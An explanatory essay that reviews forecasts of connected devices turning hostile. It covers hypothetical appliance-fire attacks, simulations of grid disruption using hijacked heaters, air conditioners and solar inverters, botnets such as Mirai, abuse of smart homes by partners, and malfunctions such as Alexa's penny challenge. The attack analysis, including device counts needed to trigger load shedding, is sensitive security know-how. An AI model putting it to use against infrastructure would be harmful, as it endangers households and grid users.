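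This prediction was closer to a warning than a forecast. Hyppönen introduced it with the words "You can imagine a conflict". His company's account of the talk (Sattler, 2017, *Future of the Future*) placed it among five predictions that were less certain than the trouble he expected when some computers' clocks run out of numbers in January 2038. Nobody can judge it wrong for another eleven years, but it depends on several conditions, and we can already check how far each one holds.

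No single model of device is in every home, so the attacker would need a flaw in a component that many products share, and Kawamoto reports that Hyppönen spoke of the software that goes into chips. In 2020 the Israeli security firm JSOF found serious flaws in one such component, a small piece of networking software that manufacturers had built into hundreds of millions of devices, from printers to infusion pumps. A flaw like this can let an attacker into many products, but an oven and a phone charger overheat in different ways, so someone would still have to write and test a separate method of starting a fire for each.

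Reaching the devices remotely is easier. Home routers normally block connections that strangers start from outside, but they let through commands from the manufacturer's server, so an attacker who took over that server could reach every unit. In June 2017, a month before Hyppönen's talk, Russian military intelligence hid destructive software called NotPetya in an update to a Ukrainian accounting program, and it wiped computers at companies around the world. Owners may also find it harder to isolate their appliances. In SC Magazine's *Cybercriminals will leverage AI, machine learning in next couple of years*, Hyppönen expected even food mixers to go online through mobile networks, where the owner's router cannot block them. A country at war could cut its links to foreign servers, but an attacker could plant the code years earlier and set it to start on a chosen date.

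The device would also need a part that can start a fire, as heaters, ovens and tumble dryers have. Chargers are a less obvious candidate. In 2020 researchers at Tencent, a Chinese technology company, rewrote the software in fast chargers so that they supplied too much voltage and burned out components in the devices plugged into them. At least 18 of the 35 models they tested were vulnerable. The attack damaged electronics but did not burn down a house, and it required either physical access to the charger or control of a phone or laptop connected to it.

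An independent cut-out could still stop the fire. In 2011 Ang Cui and Salvatore Stolfo of Columbia University sent an HP laser printer instructions to keep heating the part that melts toner onto the page. The paper turned brown and began to smoke before a thermal switch shut the printer down. HP said that changing the printer's software could not override the switch. Hyppönen himself told SC Magazine that governments already regulate electrical safety so that washing machines don't catch fire. The protection is incomplete because safety standards allow some appliances to rely partly on electronics and software, and some cheap products do not meet the standards.

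A low success rate would be enough for a disaster. American fire departments deal with roughly 900 to 1,000 home fires a day. If ten million homes had the same vulnerable heater and one heater in a thousand started a fire, there would be 10,000 fires in one night, about ten times as many as usual. Many people would die because no fire engine was free. Even so, 99.9 per cent of the attacked homes would not burn.

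Finally, a state would have to be willing to carry out such an attack. Burning families in their homes is a war crime, and a government ready to commit it in wartime probably has missiles, which are more reliable. The attacker might hope to stay anonymous, but few countries would have the skill, and the victim would probably suspect the one it was fighting. A program that starts fires could also spread beyond its target, as NotPetya did when it damaged Russian companies as well as Ukrainian ones, because the same appliances are sold in neutral countries and in the attacker's own.

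Some products already combine a shared flaw, remote access and a part that gets hot. Far fewer also lack an independent cut-out. No state is known to have tried to burn homes through ordinary appliances.

### Viruses that adapt to each device

Hyppönen's attacker would have to work out how to misuse each kind of product. In *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence* (2018), Turchin and Denkenberger imagine a computer virus that might do this work itself. It would contain narrow AI, which is very good at particular tasks but has no general human intelligence. The virus could search for security flaws and adapt to many types of hardware. It could also read a person's e-mail and write to their friends in a familiar style to trick them into installing it.

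Once it had spread, the virus could short-circuit home electrical systems to start fires, and set phones on fire. It could also make home robots attack people and self-driving cars hunt them. The virus would still be a tool of whoever made it, perhaps an army that wanted a weapon, so this prediction differs from those about AI with goals of its own.

Turchin and Denkenberger are interested in human extinction, and they concede that a virus confined to one of these domains would not cause it. They think extinction would require many viruses at once, or a single virus that could infect almost every computerised system and was designed to do maximum damage. They also think that if such viruses appeared gradually, antivirus companies could prepare and people could switch off the most vulnerable systems. The concession matters because attacks on homes are the more plausible part of the scenario,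 and thousands of house fires would be a national catastrophe without making extinction noticeably more likely.

They declined to date each risk, but thought that AI suitable for home robots could appear as early as 2024 and that the robots might become popular within a few decades. So far, software has advanced faster than robot hardware. Language models can write convincing e-mails and find security flaws, but most home robots are still vacuum cleaners and lawnmowers, and a virus cannot give them physical abilities they lack.

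### Hijacked heaters and the power grid

An attacker could also do damage without making appliances overheat. Soltan, Mittal and Poor (2018) proposed in *BlackIoT* that someone who controlled enough air conditioners and water heaters could disrupt the power grid by switching them all on at once. The cut-outs would not prevent this, because each appliance would be working as designed.

A grid has to generate as much electricity as its customers use at every moment. When demand jumps, the generators slow down, and the frequency of the current falls below its normal 50 or 60 cycles per second. If it falls too far, protective switches disconnect the generators to prevent damage, which leaves even less power. Extra demand can also overload a transmission line. The line then switches off, and its current moves to other lines, which may then overload too.

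Soltan and colleagues tested the idea in simulations. On a model of the Polish grid at its peak in summer 2008, a 1 per cent rise in demand knocked out 263 lines and left 86 per cent of demand unmet. The attacker would need to control about 210,000 air conditioners. The same attack caused no outage when the model used data from summer 2004, apparently because fewer lines were already carrying heavy loads. To study sudden changes in frequency, the researchers had to use a model with only nine junctions, in which a 30 per cent rise in demand disconnected every generator.

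They acknowledged that they had not fully modelled the automatic protections that grids already have, and that large air conditioners can take 10 to 15 seconds to reach full power, which makes a sudden jump in demand harder to produce. The hijacked appliances must also all be on the same grid, whereas somebody who wants to flood a website with traffic can use cameras in any country.

A year later, Huang, Cardenas and Baldick simulated the attack on a North American regional grid with more than 5,000 junctions, this time with the protections included (*Not Everything is Dark and Gloomy*, 2019). The most important protection is load shedding, which automatically cuts off selected groups of customers when the frequency falls, so that the rest of the grid survives.

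| Attack simulated by Huang and colleagues | Air conditioners needed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Demand rises by 1 per cent | About 820,000 | No protection has to act |
| Demand rises by 10 per cent | Over 8 million | 5 per cent of demand loses power, then the grid stabilises |
| Demand rises by 30 per cent | About 24 million | 25 per cent of demand loses power, with no total blackout |

They were surprised that a 1 per cent rise could bring down the Polish grid, because operators must normally run a grid so that it survives the loss of any single component. They suspected that the Polish model did not meet this rule. Their own results assume that every protective device works as it should and that the attack is spread evenly over the region. Load shedding, one of the protections, normally spares hospitals, but cutting off a quarter of demand would leave millions of people without power, some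 of them with medical equipment at home.

If an attacker switches on 100,000 electric heaters of 3 kilowatts each, demand rises by 300 megawatts. Huang and colleagues report that the Texas grid kept at least 2,700 megawatts in reserve, nine times that amount, in case two nuclear units failed together. Britain's grid has a smaller margin. *Load-Altering Attacks Against Power Grids* (Maksud and Lakshminarayana, 2025) simulated sudden rises in demand using a model that the country's grid operator had published. A rise of 660 megawatts pushed the frequency outside its normal range, and 1,027 megawatts triggered load shedding. With 500 megawatts of fast-acting batteries, load shedding began at 1,541 megawatts. Even without the batteries, an attacker would need at least 340,000 heaters to cut off anyone's power, and all of them would have to be off beforehand, since a heater that is already running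 cannot add to demand.

Britain had an accidental shortfall of this size on 9 August 2019. A wind farm, a gas power station and many small generators disconnected within minutes after a lightning strike, and the grid lost nearly 1,900 megawatts. Load shedding cut off about 1.1 million customers. Their power was back within about 45 minutes, although some rail passengers were stuck for hours. An attacker would need more than 600,000 heaters to cause a shortfall that large, and the result would probably also be serious disruption but not national collapse.

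These totals may overstate what a clever attacker needs. Cardenas, one of the sceptics of 2019, later co-wrote *MaDIoT 2.0* (Shekari, Cardenas and Beyah, 2022), which argues that an attacker who knows the condition of the grid could strike when and where it is least stable, instead of switching on appliances everywhere at random. The attacker may also not need to hijack appliances one by one, because companies called aggregators already control large numbers of flexible devices, such as batteries and car chargers, to help balance the grid. Breaking into an aggregator is like a class break, because a single intrusion gives access to everything the company controls. *The Dark Side of Flexibility* (Myrén, Afzal and Asplund, 2025) concludes that disrupting a national grid through aggregators would take a lot of power, but that the capacity now in place could be enough.

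The strongest recent evidence concerns solar power. Raymaker, Asiamah and colleagues (2026), in *Grid Trouble in Paradise*, found 66,379 solar devices in more than 150 countries that anyone could reach over the internet. At least 11,826 had known flaws. They then simulated an attack on the Hawaiian island of Oahu through the 571 exposed and vulnerable devices there, which controlled 41.1 megawatts. In the worst case, voltage fell more than 10 per cent below normal at 18 of the model's 37 junctions, and 6 of its 89 transmission lines were overloaded. An attacker needs far fewer solar devices than heaters because a solar inverter, which converts the panels' output into mains current, can directly raise or lower the voltage.

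The Oahu devices control an average of 72 kilowatts each, roughly ten times the output of a typical home system, so many of them probably belong to businesses or manage several inverters. Oahu's grid is also small and can't draw power from a neighbouring one. But attackers have already tried something similar on a real grid. In December 2025, according to Raymaker and colleagues, intruders used known flaws in devices exposed to the internet to carry out a coordinated attack on Polish renewable energy. It didn't cause a blackout, but a broader attack could have removed more than a gigawatt of generation at once. The targets were energy installations, and nobody is known to have caused a power cut with hijacked household appliances.

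### What hijackers have done with millions of devices

Botnets show that it is possible to take over a huge number of devices, the first step in all these predictions. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet*, by Bursztein, Cochran and colleagues, describes the network behind the attacks of late 2016, made up mainly of connected devices such as cameras, video recorders and routers. The Mirai software searched the internet for devices that still had their factory passwords, logged in and installed itself, and each new device then helped search for others. The network grew to about 600,000 devices.

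On 21 October 2016, somebody used Mirai to flood Dyn with about a terabit of data per second, according to Censys' *Mirai and Its Heirs*. Dyn helped browsers find websites, and Twitter, Netflix, PayPal and many other sites became unreachable for hours. Elon University's *The 2016 Survey* attributes the attack to tens of millions of devices, which matches Dyn's first count of internet addresses, but Dyn later lowered its estimate to 100,000 devices at most. A month later, an attempt to take over Deutsche Telekom's routers crashed them, disconnecting 900,000 customers.

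Botnets have since grown. Corero, a company that sells protection against them, estimates in a page on botnet attacks that the Aisuru and Kimwolf network contained between one and four million devices in late 2025. Sprocket Security's *The Three Million Device Takedown Reveals Why Your IoT Security Theater Failed* gives a total of three million devices for the takedown of those two botnets and two others, JackSkid and Mossad. Both companies benefit from high device counts, but the internet company Cloudflare measured a 2025 attack from Aisuru at 29.7 terabits per second, about thirty times the estimate for the Dyn attack. Kimwolf also spread through services that rent out people's home connections, which let it get past the router to other devices in the house.

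Most owners of hijacked devices never notice, which suits the hijackers. They make money by renting out the botnet or by extorting the websites it can attack, so they need each device to keep working, and setting a camera on fire would remove it from the botnet. Botnets are therefore strong evidence that attackers can get into many homes at once, but they give little reason to think attackers want to hurt the people living there.

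One exception occurred over three days in October 2023, when somebody permanently disabled more than 600,000 routers belonging to customers of one American internet provider, according to the network company Lumen. The provider had to replace them. The motive is unknown, but the attack may be the closest yet to Hyppönen's idea of consumer devices that fail physically. It was much less dangerous than a fire, although a household that depended on its internet connection to call an ambulance could have been in danger.

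### Vacuum robots and exploding pagers

Vacuum robots have wheels and usually a camera, so hijacking them frightens people more than hijacking a router. Ecovacs blamed the American break-ins of 2024 on owners reusing passwords from other websites, a common habit that would have let intruders in without any flaw in the robot. But in separate work, Dennis Giese and a fellow researcher known as Braelynn had found flaws that let them take over several Ecovacs models by Bluetooth from up to 130 metres away.

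The 2026 case was a much clearer class break. In February The Verge reported that Sammy Azdoufal, who wanted to steer his DJI robot vacuum with a games controller, had found that DJI's servers also gave him access to about 7,000 other vacuums in 24 countries. He could see through their cameras and view plans of their owners' homes. The servers checked that he was a genuine customer but didn't check which robots were his. He reported the problem instead of exploiting it, and DJI fixed it. An attacker could have used it to spy on thousands of families but could hardly have injured many of them.

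Israel's attack on Hezbollah in September 2024 killed people through thousands of everyday devices at once. Pagers exploded on 17 September after receiving a message, many of them in homes, shops and streets, and walkie-talkies exploded the next day. The dead included children. The attack relied on hidden explosives, and pagers that Hezbollah had bought elsewhere did not explode, so it does not fulfil any prediction about hacked devices.

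The attack still weakens one argument against Hyppönen's scenario, that no state would set off devices people carry into their homes, although Israel was targeting members of one organisation, not a whole population. It also suggests that a state with access to the supply chain may prefer to add something dangerous to a product rather than look for a dangerous flaw in it. This is more reliable, but somebody has to tamper with every unit, so reaching many devices takes more work than with a class break.

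### Whether attacks would make people disconnect

In the summer of 2016, the Pew Research Center and Elon University asked technology experts whether attacks in the next decade would cause significant numbers of people to disconnect. Of the 1,201 who answered, 15.5 per cent said yes and 84.5 per cent said no. Pew and Elon invited people known for their work or writing on the internet, who then chose whether to reply, so the percentages do not represent experts in general. The canvass closed on 12 August, before Mirai appeared, and did not ask how likely the attacks were.

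Most of those who answered "no" expected attacks but thought convenience would matter more to people. One anonymous professor compared the attacks to terrorism and thought people would come to treat the occasional damage as routine. But in a speech that June, Schneier had guessed that connectivity was close to its "high-water mark" and that within a few years people would be choosing what to disconnect.

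The decade ended in the summer of 2026, and the majority was right. Elon University cites an estimate of 8.4 billion connected things in use in 2017, and the research firm IoT Analytics put the number at about 21 billion for 2025. The two estimates may be based on different counting methods, but the number clearly grew. Among the respondents, David Clark of MIT expected convenience to keep attracting users unless a disaster changed their habits, and Bart Knijnenburg of Clemson University thought that only a widespread terrorist attack on digital infrastructure might make people disconnect. No hijacking of household devices since then has been frightening enough to test whether people would do so.

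## Devices used against people by those with authorised access

An account holder, a manufacturer and sometimes a public authority can control a connected device through its normal functions, without having to find a security flaw, while a person who lives with the device may have little say. Writers imagined this long before security firms began predicting murders carried out through connected devices, although they seldom said when it would happen.

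### Who controls a device in somebody else's home

Whoever sets up a smart-home device usually becomes its administrator, who can add or remove other users and decide what they may do. Brown, Harkin and Tanczer (2024), in *Safeguarding the “Internet of Things” for Victim-Survivors of Domestic and Family Violence*, examined what an abusive partner could do with that position. In early 2020 they set up 13 popular products from Australian shops, including cameras, doorbells and an air-conditioning controller, and considered each from the point of view of both an abuser and a victim. They used only the products' ordinary features, without hacking.

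By default, every user of one smart-home hub could listen to recordings of everyone else's voice commands. The number of users was not displayed prominently, so a former partner could keep access unnoticed. One home assistant could log in to a separate doorbell's account and show its live video, with no reminder to the doorbell's owner. Another hub flashed a green light while someone was watching through its camera, but it did not let people in the house see afterwards who had watched or when. On many products, anyone who could open the owner's email could also reset the password and take over. The tests show what an abuser could do with these products, but not how often it happens, and manufacturers may have changed some of the products since 2020.

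A connected device checks only the account, so it works the same way for an abuser as for an owner. A command to turn the heating down to 12 degrees is the same whether the sender wants to save money or punish a partner. *Privacy threats in intimate relationships* (2020), which Schneier wrote with the sociologist Karen Levy, gives the example of a travelling parent who uses the baby monitor to see whether their partner has put the baby to bed. Sensors don't record whether the parent is checking out of affection, out of distrust or as part of a pattern of stalking.

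Most security measures don't protect against abuse by someone with authorised access. A login code sent to the account holder's phone keeps strangers out, but the account holder may be the abuser. Brown and colleagues recommend that products show who has access and keep logs that every user can read. This would help someone whose former partner had kept access, and the logs could be evidence in court. But an abuser who still lives in the house could also read the logs, and might learn when the victim had opened the front door. Letting any occupant remove the administrator has a similar drawback, since an abuser could remove a victim who was the administrator.

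The manufacturer can also control a device, either by sending an update that adds a restriction or by shutting down the server the device depends on. People may still be able to adjust a connected thermostat by hand after its server closes, but a product that does everything through the server stops working.

### From a coin-operated door to a "century-long conflict"

Philip K. Dick's comic science-fiction novel *Ubik* (1969) is set in 1992. In the scene that Lapham's Quarterly republished as *Remembering the Future*, the door of Joe Chip's flat demands five cents to open. Chip says this is only a tip, but the contract he signed when he bought the flat makes it a compulsory fee. When he begins to unscrew the bolt with a knife, the door threatens to sue. The building's cleaning robots have also stopped coming because he is behind with his payments, and the building refuses him credit after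 a warning from a credit agency.

Chip owns the door but cannot override it, because somebody else set its rules. Dick was not making a forecast, so the absence of coin-operated front doors in 1992 doesn't count against him. Readers later treated the scene as a prediction. According to Infovore's *The door refused to open*, a tweet by Ian Steadman led people to share it as an explanation of the Internet of Things.

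The European Union funded a more systematic attempt, the SWAMI project (Safeguards in a World of Ambient Intelligence), which ran from February 2005 to July 2006. "Ambient intelligence" meant surroundings full of small computers and sensors that adapt to whoever is there. The researchers thought most descriptions of this future were too cheerful, so they wrote four gloomier stories. *Dark scenarios* (Ahonen and colleagues, 2008) presents them as futures to avoid, but the team also checked that the technology was plausible and looked for press reports of similar events.

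In the first story, an outside blackmailer locks Paul Sebastiani out of his home's systems. Meanwhile, his teenage son Ricardo unlocks Paul's computer with a printed picture of his father's iris, gets round the parental controls and spends 200 euros. *Dark scenarios* calls this "insider ID theft" and points out that people who know each other can also breach privacy. The researchers were right to consider threats within the family, but their victim is the person in charge of the system, who in abuse between partners is often the abuser.

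In another of the stories, a data company requires its staff to have location implants and to let it check the sensors in their homes and cars. The team set this story about a decade ahead, the closest the project came to giving a date. Such implants have not become a normal condition of employment.

The campaigner and novelist Cory Doctorow made the most general prediction in *The Coming War on General Computation*, a talk to hackers in Berlin in December 2011 (Doctorow, 2011). His starting point was that nobody knows how to build a computer that can run every program except the ones somebody dislikes. A company that wants a machine to do only one job therefore sells a complete computer with hidden software that blocks everything else. Other people then set the machine's rules "over the objection of the computer's owner". Film and music companies had wanted this control to stop copying.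 Doctorow expected much more powerful industries, and governments worried about things like the software in self-driving cars, to demand it too as cars and hearing aids became computers.

Doctorow called this a "century-long conflict", so nobody can show he was wrong until about 2111. Another difficulty with his argument is that the locks he objected to can protect people. A pacemaker that accepted software from anyone would be easier to attack. He wanted owners to be able to inspect their devices and stop programs that worked against them. That would solve the problem for owners with the right skills, but it would do little for someone living with a partner's device.

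### Companies and authorities that kept control

Doctorow's example of a device already on sale was the Nintendo 3DS, a handheld games console that updated itself and stopped working if it found signs that someone had altered its software. Later cases affected people who had not altered anything. In 2014 Nest, a smart-home company owned by Google, bought Revolv, which made a $300 hub for controlling lights, locks and other devices. Nest shut down Revolv's servers in May 2016, which made the hubs useless. Staff at the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) investigated and were concerned that buyers would not have expected the hubs to stop working and could not reasonably have avoided the loss. They closed the case in July without taking action, partly because Revolv had sold few hubs and Nest was offering full refunds.

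In September 2016 many HP printers started rejecting cheaper ink cartridges from other companies because of software HP had put in the printers months earlier. HP said it was protecting its technology and print quality. Italy's competition authority fined the company 10 million euros in 2020, partly because HP had not clearly told buyers about the restriction. Regulators in these cases objected mainly to the lack of warning, not to the remote control itself. Many buyers still cannot tell how long a product will work. In 2024 FTC staff looked at the web pages for 184 connected products and found that nearly 89 per cent did not say how long the manufacturer would provide software updates.

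The closest real equivalent of Dick's door is probably a car that a lender can disable remotely. The New York Times reported in 2014 that lenders had put remote switches in about two million American vehicles to prevent the engine from starting when a borrower missed a payment. A mother in Las Vegas who was three days late with a payment could not drive her sick daughter to hospital. In 2023 the US consumer-finance regulator sued a loan company, alleging that it had wrongly disabled borrowers' cars thousands of times.

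Public bodies and utilities have used the same kind of control. Doctorow cited the Lower Merion School District, near Philadelphia, which in 2010 turned out to have photographed students thousands of times through their school laptops, including when they were asleep or undressed at home. The district later paid $610,000 to settle lawsuits. On a hot day in August 2022, the electricity company Xcel Energy locked the thermostats of about 22,000 Colorado households during a power shortage, so they could not turn up their air conditioning. The customers had voluntarily joined the scheme in exchange for a discount and could usually override the company's settings. Some had not realised that the company could prevent this.

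### Abuse by partners

In June 2018 The New York Times described women whose air conditioning switched itself off, whose door code changed every day or whose doorbell rang when nobody was there. Academic studies have since found the same kind of abuse. *It's the Equivalent of Feeling Like You're in Jail* (Stephenson, Almansoori and colleagues, 2023) draws on 20 interviews, containing first-hand and second-hand accounts, about how survivors recognise abuse through connected devices and what they can do about it. It reports that abusers used tools including smart thermostats, hidden cameras and GPS trackers. Twenty interviews are enough to establish that this abuse happens and how, but too few to estimate how common it is.

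*Abuse Vectors* (2023), by the same researchers, analysed web pages about abuse through smart devices and divided the abuse into four patterns: covert spying, unauthorised access, repurposing a device, and using it as intended. The last is the hardest for a manufacturer to prevent because the device is working properly, as when a jealous husband uses a home camera to check who is there.

Much of this abuse is surveillance. *Supporting Socially Constrained Private Communications with SecureWhispers* (2025) reports that earlier research on connected devices shows a heavy focus on audio and video, and that abusers often have access to shared accounts and even to the partner's phone. Abusers also use devices to change conditions in the home. *Still unsafe* (2026) describes abusers who remotely raise and lower the temperature of the home or its water to make the victim think she is going crazy.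 It blames designers who assumed a "harmonious household". The physical danger is usually small compared with that of an insulin pump, but fear and self-doubt can do serious harm and may make it harder for a victim to leave.

Such misuse has also led to at least one criminal conviction. In 2018 a British court jailed Ross Cairns for 11 months for stalking his estranged wife. He had used a phone app to listen to her through a wall-mounted tablet that controlled the heating and lights in the family home.

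Figures from support services are much less precise. Brown and colleagues cite a survey in which 99.3 per cent of Australian frontline workers had clients who experienced abuse through technology. The British charity Refuge said that 72 per cent of the women who used its services in 2019 had experienced it. Both figures cover all abuse through technology, including threatening messages and phone tracking, so the share involving a thermostat or doorbell could be small. Nobody appears to have published a reliable national count of abuse through smart-home devices alone.

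*These cameras are just like the Eye of Sauron* (2026) examines how domestic workers in Britain see the threats from AI-driven devices in the homes where they work. A nanny or cleaner has even less control over these devices than a partner does, and she could lose her job for objecting to a camera.

### Whether this is hostility or ordinary misuse

None of these cases is evidence that devices will become hostile to people. A controlling husband could dictate the temperature at home before thermostats went online, and a company that ends a service or collects a debt is doing business, however badly it treats its customers. These cases could therefore be classed as ordinary misuse or commerce and left out of a discussion of hostile devices.

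People who work with victims can reply that the device is working against the person in the cold bedroom, whatever the cause. But that would also be true of a thermostat with a broken sensor, whereas here the husband is using the thermostat for his own purpose.

To change the temperature on an unconnected thermostat, an abusive man would have to be in the house, and the woman he is targeting would see him at the dial. If the thermostat is connected and he has access to the app, he can change the temperature at three in the morning from another town, months after she has changed the locks, and she may not know that anyone did it. The device therefore contributes to the harm.

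The commercial cases vary more. Nest wanted to stop running some servers and gained nothing from annoying its customers, so its conflict with them was real but minor, and it refunded them. The car lenders relied on the hardship of losing a car to make people pay. They had a legal claim to the money, but the car still worked against its driver, as Chip's door did against him.

### Why there were so few dated forecasts

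Forecasters can put a date on the first murder through a connected device because it hasn't happened yet, but abuse through valid accounts has no such obvious starting point. Lower Merion's cameras had made the news more than two years before IID's press release, and abuse at home usually consists of many small acts, each of which might look like an ordinary disagreement, such as one about the heating.

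The security companies behind most of the predictions also had few products to sell that would stop someone with a valid password. Governments overlooked this kind of misuse too. Brown and colleagues found that Britain's 2022 law on connected products, the EU's Cybersecurity Act and Australia's voluntary code did not highlight domestic abuse.

Researchers can also miss threats from within the household. *User Perceptions of Smart Home IoT Privacy* (2018) was based on interviews with eleven smart-home owners, who worried about hackers, companies and governments but never mentioned a threat from someone they lived with. The researchers warned against taking this as reassurance, because people who are unsafe at home are less likely to volunteer for such a study. Volunteers may also tend to be the people who bought and set up the devices, who have the least reason to fear the administrator.

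Even so, someone in 2012 could have made a clearly testable prediction that by 2020 a court would convict a person of stalking a partner through the controls of a smart home. It would have come true with the Cairns case, more than a year before the deadline.

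## Faults and accidents described as hostility

In many cases where people accuse a device of turning on them, nobody intended what it did, unlike when an abusive partner turns down a thermostat. Reports of these cases often describe the device's behavior accurately but leave out the command, sensor reading or web page that caused it, which a bystander can't see.

### A dangerous answer from a smart speaker

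In December 2021 a ten-year-old American girl asked Alexa, the voice assistant on her family's Amazon Echo speaker, for a challenge. Alexa suggested plugging a phone charger halfway into a socket and touching a penny to the exposed prongs, which can cause a shock or a fire. The girl's mother, Kristin Livdahl, shouted "No, Alexa, no!" The girl did not try it.

The BBC's headline, "Alexa tells 10-year-old girl to touch live plug with penny", was accurate, but it would also have fit a deliberate attempt to kill her. Alexa had searched the web and read out part of an article that warned parents about a dangerous stunt spreading on TikTok. The software had found text that matched the request but had not taken the surrounding warning into account. Amazon said it had corrected the error.

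In 2024, Google's AI search summaries recommended adding glue to pizza sauce, apparently because of an old joke on the discussion site Reddit. Correcting that one answer does not remove the weakness that produced it.

### Two fatal crashes in hands-free mode

On the night of 24 February 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E travelling at about 75 miles an hour hit a stationary Honda on a motorway in San Antonio, Texas, killing the Honda's driver. The car in front of the Ford had changed lanes just in time to avoid the Honda. The Ford was using BlueCruise, which steers and controls speed while the driver watches the road with hands off the wheel. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) reports that neither the Ford's driver nor BlueCruise braked or steered away.

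The investigators concluded that the driver had been distracted, probably by the navigation screen, and had relied too much on the automation. A camera in the Ford checks whether the driver is looking ahead, but a brief glance at the road reset its timer, so a driver could look away repeatedly without getting a warning. The emergency braking probably could not have coped with a stationary car at that speed in the dark. Such systems have to ignore many stationary objects, such as signs and bridges, or they would brake constantly. The Honda's driver was drunk, which may be why the car had stopped in the middle lane.

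Eight days later, another Mach-E in the same mode killed two people in Philadelphia. Its driver was drunk and probably using her phone. The car was doing 72 miles an hour through roadworks with a limit of 45, and the NTSB criticised Ford for letting the hands-free system run at that speed. The camera could not distinguish a driver looking at the road from one looking at a phone held in front of it.

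Both crashes were faults in the sense used here, although people made serious mistakes in each. Ford wanted a feature that customers would enjoy, and it gained nothing from a collision.

### A restaurant robot in the wrong dance mode

In early 2026 a humanoid robot at a Haidilao hot pot restaurant in Cupertino, California, knocked chopsticks and dishes off a table while it danced. Three employees had to duck under its swinging hands as they tried to hold it. VCPost's *Dancing Robot Turns Violent at California Restaurant, Staff Struggle to Restrain It* (2026) described the robot as violent, and Fox Business' *Restaurant robot goes haywire, sends tableware flying* called the episode a "sudden attack".

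*Dancing humanoid robot loses control, knocks over tableware at Haidilao* (Ngo, 2026) reports that, according to an employee, someone had accidentally switched on a more vigorous dance. The restaurant said staff had moved the robot close to the table at a guest's request. The woman who filmed the incident told viewers that the robot did not seem to be hitting the table on purpose, according to KTVU's *Dancing robot won't stop routine at Cupertino hot pot restaurant*. No independent investigator has confirmed the restaurant's account, but it explains everything in the video.

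More worryingly, an employee was trying to open the robot's control app while holding on to the robot. Factories usually have emergency stop buttons within reach. When a robot at Tesla's plant in Austin pinned an engineer and dug its claws into his back and arm, another worker pressed the button. Somebody had forgotten to switch off one of the three robots on the line, according to Infobae's *Cinco casos en los que un robot atacó a un humano* (2026).

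A robot trying to keep its balance can also look furious. In July 2025 a humanoid hanging from a hoist thrashed until the hoist fell over, narrowly missing the technicians. Its handler, Cix Liv of the robot-fighting company REK, explained that his team had run a full-body control program while the robot's feet were off the ground (Ngo (2025), in *'Fighter' humanoid robot thrashes violently, sparking safety fears*). Such a program normally corrects a tilt by pushing against the floor. Without a floor to push against, it still detects an error and may respond with larger movements. New Atlas' *Why did this humanoid robot go nuts and nearly injure its handlers?* suggested a similar cause for the behavior of a robot tethered by the head in a May 2025 clip, though the manufacturer had not confirmed this cause.

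Liv first posted the July video with the comment that the robot had "completely lost his mind", and asked people to make it go viral so that he could pay for repairs. Futurism could not tell whether the incident was a publicity stunt. Viewers thought the robot was trying to break free, according to Popular Science's *2025 proved humanoid robots are here to stay. And fall down* (2025). The magazine also wrote that a robot that seemed to lunge at an elderly spectator at a Chinese festival in February 2025 had probably tripped over part of the barrier.

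In September 2026 a customer in an electronics shop in Saratov, Russia, pushed a humanoid robot, which then moved towards him making kicking movements. Adevărul's *Roboții umanoizi încep să creeze probleme* lists programming, contact sensors and a remote operator as possible causes. If an operator made it kick the man, it was a hostile device carrying out the operator's aim. The video does not show what caused the movements, so it is too early to call the incident a fault, and there is even less basis for calling it revenge.

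### Why people read intention into machines

People see purposes in much simpler things than humanoid robots. In 1944 the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed 34 students a short film of two triangles and a circle moving around a rectangle, and asked them to write what happened. Only one student described it almost entirely in geometrical terms. Nearly all the others wrote about characters who chased each other, fought or hid.

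Experiments with robots suggest that people are especially quick to see intention when a machine puts them at a disadvantage. Elaine Short and colleagues at Yale (2010) had 60 people play rock-paper-scissors against a humanoid robot. In one version the robot sometimes announced victory in a round it had lost, and in another it changed its hand after seeing the player's. Players tended to treat the false announcement as a malfunction and the changed hand as cheating, although both gave the robot the same undeserved win.

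Changing its hand also required the robot to move more, which could have explained the result. Alexandru Litoiu and colleagues (2015) therefore had 83 people play against a robot that always changed its hand, sometimes to win and sometimes to lose or draw. Players were more likely to report the change, and far more likely to protest, when it turned the robot's loss into a win. Carey Morewedge (2009) found a similar bias without a robot. In a game about dividing money, people who received unusually stingy offers were more likely than those who received unusually generous ones to believe that their partner was a human and not a computer.

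These findings fit the restaurant and festival videos quite well, because each machine seemed to threaten somebody and the cause was out of sight. But they come from laboratory games, and a player who shouts "cheat!" may not think the robot has a mind. Livdahl presumably did not think Alexa could feel ashamed. Talking about a machine's aims is often just a quick way to describe what it is likely to do next. This works well for a chess program but badly for a robot that has lost its footing, because cutting the power will help and calming it down or apologising will not.

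The same habit can make people too trusting. Adam Waytz, Joy Heafner and Nicholas Epley (2014) put 100 people in a driving simulator and gave some of them a self-driving car with a name, Iris, and a human voice. Those participants trusted their car more than others trusted an identical car without these features. BlueCruise has no such personality, but the investigators in San Antonio and Philadelphia also blamed excessive trust.

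### Yampolskiy's forecast of more and worse failures

In *Fighting malevolent AI*, published in The Conversation, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy called machines becoming self-aware and rebelling perhaps the least likely way for dangerous AI to arise. He thought deliberate misuse, engineering mistakes and the system's surroundings were much more likely causes, and that deliberate misuse was the most dangerous.

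*Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity* (2016), by Roman Yampolskiy and a co-author using the name M. S. Spellchecker, lists reported failures from 1959 onwards. They include a false warning of nuclear attack in 1983, a factory robot that killed a worker in 2015 and Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which users taught to post racist messages. The examples become more frequent towards the end of the list. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker expected failures to become steadily more frequent and more serious, and generalised that an AI designed to do something will eventually fail to do it. They gave no rate or deadline.

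Recorded AI incidents rose from 149 in 2023 to 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025, according to Stanford University's AI Index, which uses a public collection called the AI Incident Database. Editors compile that database largely from news reports and submissions, so it records what people noticed and thought worth reporting. The number of recorded incidents is roughly the amount of use, multiplied by the harm per use, multiplied by the share of harms that somebody records. If use triples and the share of harms recorded doubles, the count rises sixfold even though each use is no more dangerous.

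The number of reported AI incidents can rise even as danger falls, because use is also growing. OpenAI reported about 100 million weekly users of ChatGPT in November 2023 and 800 million in October 2025. If all AI use had grown eightfold and reporting had stayed the same, a rise from 149 incidents to 362 would mean that harm per use had fallen by about 70 per cent. Neither assumption is safe, since one chatbot is a poor measure of all AI, and journalists may have stopped covering failures that would have made the news in 2023.

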